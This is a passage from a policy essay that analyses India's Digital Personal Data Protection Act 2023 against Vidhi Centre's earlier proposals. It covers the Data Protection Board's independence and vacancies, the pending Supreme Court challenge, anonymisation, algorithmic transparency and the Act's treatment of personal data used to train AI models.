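Vidhi's case is most doubtful on transfers of sensitive data abroad. The 2019 bill allowed them under contracts that the regulator had approved. The Joint Committee wanted the regulator to consult the central government each time and to refuse contracts against "public policy or State policy". Goyal and colleagues objected that the government would be intervening in private business case by case, although the regulator had the relevant experts. They also warned that the government might use its own policies to void lawful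 contracts. They cited a 1986 Supreme Court judgment, *Central Inland Water Transport Corporation v Brojo Nath Ganguly*, which distinguished public policy from the policy of a particular government.

Another part of the same clause, 34(1)(c), let the regulator allow transfers of sensitive data for a specific purpose. The committee wanted the regulator to consult the government here too, with the stated aim of uniformity with the bill's other transfer provisions. Vidhi agreed without giving a reason, which is difficult to reconcile with its view that consultation should be removed for contracts. One possible defence is that permission for a whole class of data resembles a policy decision, whereas a contract concerns particular companies. But clause 34(1)(c) was not limited to classes of data, so consultation under it could also have brought the government into individual cases. The committee's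 uniformity argument would also have been much weaker if Parliament had followed Vidhi and removed consultation for contracts.

Under the 2018 draft, which Vidhi had helped to write, the Chief Justice of India or another Supreme Court judge would have chaired the committee that selected the regulator's members. The 2019 bill replaced that committee with three senior civil servants. When the Joint Committee proposed adding technical, legal and academic experts, Goyal and colleagues at Vidhi welcomed the change as more inclusive, but they did not ask for a judge to be put back on the committee. They insisted that the member responsible for law should have a formal legal qualification.

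They defended the regulator's powers more firmly elsewhere. They opposed giving the government the regulator's power to set rules for registering data auditors. They also welcomed a change that let the regulator, rather than the government, decide which social media companies should have extra duties, because this would reduce the appearance of bias.

### From Authority to Board

The Board differs from the regulator that Vidhi was defending in several ways.

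| Feature | Data Protection Authority in the 2019 bill | Data Protection Board in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Power to make regulations | Yes | No |
| Inquiries on its own initiative | Yes | No |
| Members' terms | Five years, without reappointment | Two years, with reappointment possible |
| Binding government directions | On policy | No general power |
| Compensation for people harmed | Available | Not available |

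The Board can act only after a report of a data breach, a complaint, a reference from a government or a court's direction. It cannot start an inquiry into a ministry's practices on its own. This matters most when people do not know how a public body is using their data.

The Act comes closer than the 2021 text did to Vidhi's position on government directions to the regulator. Section 28(1) requires the Board to function "as an independent body", and the government has no general power to tell it how to decide cases. But the government appoints the members and decides after two years whether to reappoint them, so a member who wants another term has a reason to avoid offending it. The Board also needs the government's approval to hire staff.

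The dispute over department heads is moot under the Act, which punishes breaches with fines and creates no criminal offences. The Board can fine a ministry, but under section 34 the money goes to the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account, so a fine on a central ministry would return to the government that paid it. The fine might still embarrass the ministry, but no official would be personally liable under the Act.

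The Act also ends the approval of individual transfer contracts. Section 16 allows companies to send data to any country unless the government restricts transfers there. The Referencer suggested a partly similar alternative, which was to sort countries into red, yellow and green groups according to their data protection laws. But the Act provides only for restricted countries and does not require the government to assess their laws.

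### Kumar's criticism

Vidhi co-founder Alok Prasanna Kumar was more critical in a personal article for Global Voices in August 2023. He said the Act's two main failings were the lack of a strong regulator and the government's power to exempt itself. He called the Board "toothless" because it cannot make regulations and has little power to enforce its orders against large technology companies. He also objected that nobody outside the government had a say in appointments, and argued that the exemption power had no procedural or substantive limits.

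The Board has more formal power than "toothless" suggests. It can summon witnesses, demand documents and impose fines of up to 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees for failing to take reasonable security precautions. After fining a company at least twice, it can advise the government to block the company's service. However, the text gives some support to Kumar's point about enforcement. Section 30 makes the appeal tribunal's orders enforceable like those of a civil court, but the Act has no matching provision for the Board's orders.

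His criticism of the exemption power is stronger on procedure than on substance. Section 17(2)(a) does list grounds, and a court could strike down a notification unrelated to them. But terms like "public order" are broad, and without written reasons a court would have little to examine.

### The Supreme Court challenge

Several petitioners have asked the Supreme Court to strike down parts of the Act. Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026) dates the lead petition, by the transparency activist Venkatesh Nayak, to 2 February 2026. Nayak's petition challenges sections 17(1)(c) and 17(2), among others, and the rules for choosing the Board's members.

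Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI* (2026) sets out the petitioners' arguments. Nayak argues that nobody reviews how the exemptions are used, so they lack the safeguards a proportionate law needs and enable disproportionate surveillance. Nayak also argues that the central government dominates the Board's selection committees, created by the 2025 rules, although it is likely to appear before the Board as a party. In a connected petition, Geeta Seshu and another petitioner argue that the Act abandons the Srikrishna Committee's report, which Vidhi also used as a benchmark in 2022. They also object to the lack of compensation for people harmed by a breach.

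Nayak also challenges section 36, which allows the central government to demand information from the Board, companies and online intermediaries. The petition describes this power as having no stated purpose or limit. The section in fact applies only "for the purposes of this Act", but that phrase is loose and the section does not provide for independent review. Under rule 23(2), the government can also stop a company from telling people that it has handed over their data, if telling them is likely to affect national security or sovereignty. A person targeted by an intelligence agency might therefore not learn of the disclosure from either the agency or the company.

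On 16 February the court asked the government to respond, refused to suspend the Act and referred the case to a larger bench. A three-judge bench, the same size as before, heard the petitioners on 7 August. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to DPDP Act* (2026), that day's argument centred on journalism and the Act's amendment to the Right to Information Act 2005. The amendment removes a test that allowed officials to release personal information when the public interest justified it. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta told the court that the government would file its justification for the law within two weeks.

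In October, an association of 21 digital news publishers joined the challenge. Roy and Chatterjee (2026) report in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law* that the judges again declined to suspend the law without hearing the government, and set the next hearing for 17 November. The exemptions in section 17 do not take effect until mid-May 2027, so the court could rule on them before any agency uses them.

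### A Board without members

The Board had no chairperson or members as of 14 November 2026, a year after the government established it, according to an unnamed ministry official cited in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The ministry had invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May, with a 30-day deadline.

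The vacancies mattered more from November, when companies could first register as consent managers. Prokerala's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that the ministry opened an online portal for applications, which the Board is supposed to assess. A company could therefore apply before the Board had anyone to decide its application. In *DPDP Dilemma* (2026), Verma questioned whether the Board was ready for this work.

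*India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) reports that courts have also been directing litigants to the Board. Section 39 of the Act, already in force, bars civil courts from hearing matters that the Board has power to decide. Most of those powers do not begin until May 2027, so a litigant could argue that the bar does not yet apply to most disputes. Section 28(1), which requires the Board to function independently, also takes effect in May 2027, but the government has had the power to choose the Board's members since November 2025.

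## Non-personal data, algorithms and AI training

The drafts differed on what data the law should cover. The Joint Committee thought it impossible to distinguish personal from non-personal data, so it wanted one law and one regulator for both. In the Referencer, Goyal and colleagues accepted a single regulator but opposed a single law.

### One law or two

The committee had argued that much non-personal data is anonymised personal data. Goyal and colleagues replied that most data never concerned a person, citing weather, military and geospatial data. They gave no figures, and the proportion matters little to a patient whose records have been anonymised. But their examples show that the two kinds of data are often easy to tell apart.

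The 2019 bill required anonymisation to be irreversible, so Vidhi argued that anonymised data could threaten privacy only if someone found a way to re-identify it. It noted that clause 82 already made re-identification a crime, and argued that Parliament could strengthen that clause while keeping the distinction between personal and non-personal data.

They also pointed out that one regulator can enforce several statutes. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, oversees banks under a 1949 Act and foreign exchange under a 1999 Act. The Data Protection Authority could likewise have enforced a separate law on non-personal data, once the government had decided its purpose. The 2021 text did not settle that purpose and left the response to breaches of non-personal data to government rules. Goyal and colleagues objected that the committee had not explained why such data needed protection.

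Their argument about anonymised data is weaker because it assumes that anonymisation works. A hospital might delete patients' names from its records but leave their dates of birth, postcodes and dates of admission. Anyone with another list of names, birth dates and addresses could match some of the entries and recover the names. In October 2026 the ministry responsible for the Act acknowledged this problem in a draft framework for AI training: "Simple anonymization won't work due to re-identification risks and utility loss" (quoted in Business Standard, *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy*, 2026).

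The committee was therefore right that the boundary between personal and non-personal data is hard to draw for data derived from people. A criminal penalty may deter some offenders, but a company can re-identify records on its own computers without anyone noticing. Still, putting both kinds of data in one statute would not have made the hospital's records harder to match. A strict technical standard for anonymisation would do more, and a law limited to personal data can include one.

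Sukriti and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Looking Beyond Individual Privacy* that data can harm people without identifying anyone. They cite a 2020 study of predictive policing in Delhi, where police mapped emergency calls and recorded crime to find "hotspots". The maps reflected past bias and led to heavier policing of marginalised communities, even without personal data. Vidhi's claim that non-personal data poses no privacy threat apart from re-identification was therefore too strong. But the 2021 text mostly addressed breaches of such data, so it would have done little for those communities either.

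The Act follows Vidhi in covering only personal data, which section 2(t) defines as data about an individual "who is identifiable by or in relation to such data". But it does not make re-identification an offence, the safeguard on which Vidhi's argument depended. A company that re-identifies the hospital's patients would be processing personal data, so it would need consent or another legal ground and could face a fine.

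The Act also drops the 2019 bill's express reference to inferences drawn for profiling. An inference about a named person probably still counts as personal data, but a risk score for a whole neighbourhood probably does not.

### Explaining algorithms

The Joint Committee wanted data fiduciaries to use fair algorithms and disclose their methods of processing. Goyal and colleagues agreed, but proposed a "slight modification" that companies should disclose their algorithms "to the extent technologically feasible" and describe them in terms a reasonable, non-technical user could understand. They added the feasibility limit because developers had questioned how far anyone can explain a "black box", a system whose reasoning even its makers cannot fully trace.

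The modification was more than slight because their wording omits fairness, so a lender could comply by clearly describing an unfair algorithm. It also does not settle who decides what is feasible. They were stricter about data portability, the right to move one's data to another service, where they welcomed a change that would require companies to demonstrate technical infeasibility under regulations instead of just asserting it. The same test would have strengthened their clause on algorithms.

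They proposed a narrow trade-secret exception to portability, arguing that a company that had to alter its technical architecture to export data could lose a competitive advantage and have less reason to develop new designs. They proposed no such exception for algorithms, although disclosing an algorithm seems more likely to reveal a trade secret than exporting one customer's data. The Act contains no right to portability, so the dispute is moot. People who have consented can ask for a summary of their data, but not for a copy to take to a competitor.

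Vidhi also opposed adding "psychological manipulation which impairs autonomy of the individual" to the bill's list of harms. Goyal and colleagues argued that recommendation systems constantly cater to users' preferences, and that nobody could identify the point at which this becomes manipulation. They expected the phrase to enlarge the category of sensitive data and deter useful personalisation. They accepted that manipulation was a problem, but preferred that services tell users what data they collect and which factors determine their recommendations, and let users refuse or opt out of personalisation.

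A regulator could enforce an opt-out more easily than a ban on manipulation, because it can test whether the opt-out works. However, an opt-out protects only those who use it, and people may not realise they are being manipulated. The Act contains neither proposal. It does not define harm and gives no specific right to refuse personalised recommendations, although people can withdraw consent where the personalisation depends on it.

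Rule 13 of the 2025 rules is the nearest equivalent to the algorithm clause. It applies only to significant data fiduciaries, which the government designates according to factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data. They must use due diligence to verify that their technical measures, including algorithmic software, are not likely to pose a risk to the rights of data principals. They must also arrange a yearly impact assessment and audit, and have the significant findings reported to the Board.

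Vidhi's clause would have required every data fiduciary to give users an explanation. Rule 13 covers far fewer companies and does not require an explanation, but it does make them look for risks, which Vidhi's wording did not. The scope of that duty depends on what "rights" means. If it means only the rights listed in the Act, such as access and correction, a company might not have to check whether its algorithm discriminates. The Act also sets no numerical thresholds for designating the companies that Rule 13 covers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* suggests that how AI companies are treated could therefore depend on how threatening the government considers their products.

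The duty in section 8(3) to ensure complete and accurate data also binds companies outside rule 13. Kazia and Kittane (2026), in *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework*, apply this duty to an employer that assesses staff with an AI system. If the system fills gaps in an employee's record with invented details, the employer may have to ensure those details do not affect the decision.

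### AI training and a user's own public posts

Vidhi appears to have published no position on training AI models with personal data. The Referencer came out ten months before ChatGPT made the subject prominent. Some of Vidhi's technology staff work on AI, however. According to the biographies published with Vidhi's 2025 submission on the draft rules, Shehnaz Ahmed has worked on AI with ministries and regulators, and Vrinda Pareek, before joining Vidhi, assisted an amicus curiae (a neutral adviser to the court) in India's first copyright case about AI models.

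The Act has no special rules for AI, so a company that trains a chatbot on personal data needs consent or must rely on one of the Act's listed uses, unless the data is excluded or exempt. The largest exclusion, section 3(c)(ii), covers personal data that the data principal has made public or that someone else has published under a legal obligation. The Act's illustration is a blogger who shares her personal data on social media. A developer can copy her posts and train on them without asking her, and the Act gives her no right to have them erased.

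The exclusion of public data is close to the opposite of an earlier plan. Digital Watch's *AI platforms banned from processing publicly available personal data in India?* reports that a leaked version of the 2023 bill would have required explicit consent for processing such data, and dropped an earlier exception for search engines. The exclusion also goes further than comparable laws. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that Singapore waives consent for public data but keeps other duties, while European law doesn't exempt public data.

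The government has described the Act differently. In August 2024 a minister, Jitin Prasada, told the upper house that the Act's consent requirements cover the scraping, or automated collection, of public user data from websites. Mondaq's *India’s first GenAI litigation and the case for a statutory licensing model* reports that the ministry gave Parliament a similar answer about AI training in February 2025. These answers cannot override section 3(c)(ii), but they are correct for public data that the section does not cover.

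Much publicly available data might fall outside the exemption. In *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act*, Darugar and Rajkotwala (2026) ask whether people have "made" data public if a platform's default settings published it, and what happens to scraped copies after they delete the original. A blogger who describes her sister's illness also publishes data about her sister, who may not have agreed. Darugar and Rajkotwala want the Board to clarify such cases, which it could do only through individual decisions or non-binding guidance.

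Developers have a reasonable case for excluding some public data. Sahay, a lawyer writing for IAPP, describes a research collective that wanted to build a multilingual model to answer questions about parliamentary debates. Asking everyone named in the debates for consent would be unworkable, and a strict rule would favour large firms that can afford to license data. The privacy argument against an exclusion is that public data can reveal more when combined. Someone who mentions a medicine in one post and a neighbourhood in another may not expect a system to link the two and infer an illness.

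Sahay proposes that scraping be permitted in defined circumstances and that developers disclose the categories of data they use. That would meet the developers' main objection while giving the blogger some protection. Parliament would have to amend the Act to apply this proposal to data that only section 3(c)(ii) excludes.

### Photographs posted by someone else

If a wedding guest posts a group photograph with everyone's names, the exclusion does not cover the other guests' data, because they did not make it public themselves and the guest who posted it had no legal duty to do so. Kazia and Kittane read the exclusion too broadly when they place datasets scraped from public webpages outside the Act without distinguishing who posted the data.

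A developer would need each guest's consent, because none of the listed uses fits. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a company scraping the web usually has no relationship with the people in its data and no practical way to contact them. In Europe a developer could try to rely on legitimate interests, although regulators there still disagree about how far that ground justifies scraping. Without consent, an Indian developer would have to leave the photograph out, make the guests unidentifiable or rely on the research exemption.

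The Act is hard to enforce here, partly because a guest who neither consented nor volunteered the data has no right to ask whether the photograph is in a training set. Some foreign developers also fall outside the Act, which covers processing abroad only if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India.

### The research exemption

Section 17(2)(b) exempts processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics, if nobody uses the personal data to take a decision specific to a data principal. The processing must also meet the standards in the Second Schedule to the 2025 rules (EY, 2025), which include using only necessary data and keeping it secure.

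The exemption does not exclude companies. Darugar and Rajkotwala accept that commercial research can qualify, but doubt that training a commercial model usually will. They argue that a product that scores, ranks or recommends people influences decisions about them even if a human makes the final choice, so its developer should lose the exemption for any data the Act covers.

That reading protects people well but fits the wording poorly in some cases. A company might train a recruitment model on the records of 10,000 past applicants and then use it to score a new one. The company takes a decision about the new applicant, but it is arguable whether it uses the earlier applicants' data to do so. The developer of a general chatbot that only answers questions about history could more easily argue that it meets this condition, but would still have to show that the training was research and that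 the personal data was necessary for it.

### Customer chat logs

A bank customer who types a question into a support chat volunteers her data for the purpose of getting an answer. Kazia and Kittane conclude that an AI system can process a prompt on this basis without separate consent. Training a new model is a different purpose, so the bank would need to ask for her consent with a notice that mentions training. If she discusses her husband's account, her consent does not cover his data.

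If she later withdraws consent and the bank has to erase her data, it can delete the chat log and leave it out of the next training run. Removing the log's influence from a model already trained on it is much harder. Darugar and Rajkotwala argue that nobody can meaningfully isolate or remove personal data once a model has been trained on it. Kazia and Kittane cite European commentary that recommends training on anonymised data or retraining the model without the person's data.

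The Act does not specify whether erasure extends to the model. Section 6(5) helps the bank because withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. But if the model can still reproduce the customer's phone number, the bank will struggle to argue that it has erased her data. Her claim is much weaker if the model retains only general patterns of speech.

Kazia and Kittane suggest that companies can limit the problem by relying less on consent and more on the listed uses. This works less well for volunteered data, because people keep their section 12 rights over it, including erasure. Section 17(3) lets the government exempt startups and other companies from the general duty to erase data, but people can still request erasure under section 12.

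### Anonymised records

If nobody in a set of hospital records is identifiable, a developer can train an AI model on the records without complying with the Act. But King Stubb & Kasiva, a law firm, warns that partial anonymisation does not necessarily take a dataset outside the Act. The hospital also processes personal data when it anonymises the records, so it needs a legal ground or an exemption to do so.

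The ministry's draft framework, prepared with the iSPIRT Foundation, a technology think tank, would keep raw records away from developers. According to Business Standard, hospitals, banks and public agencies would make data available for training inside secure environments, under machine-readable contracts. The framework also uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to a computation to hide each person's contribution. In the standard definition, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, or about 11 per cent if ε is 0.1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

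This method addresses the weakness in Vidhi's 2022 argument more directly than a criminal penalty, because it limits what anyone can learn about a patient. But the framework is only a draft, and it would not stop a model from producing unfair results for a group. Legislation on AI might prevent such results. Kazia and Kittane wrote in March 2026 that the government saw no need for a separate AI law. Pattanaik (2026) reports in *From Guidelines to Law* that by September the government had said one might be necessary, and argues that such a law should hold the state to the same standard as business.
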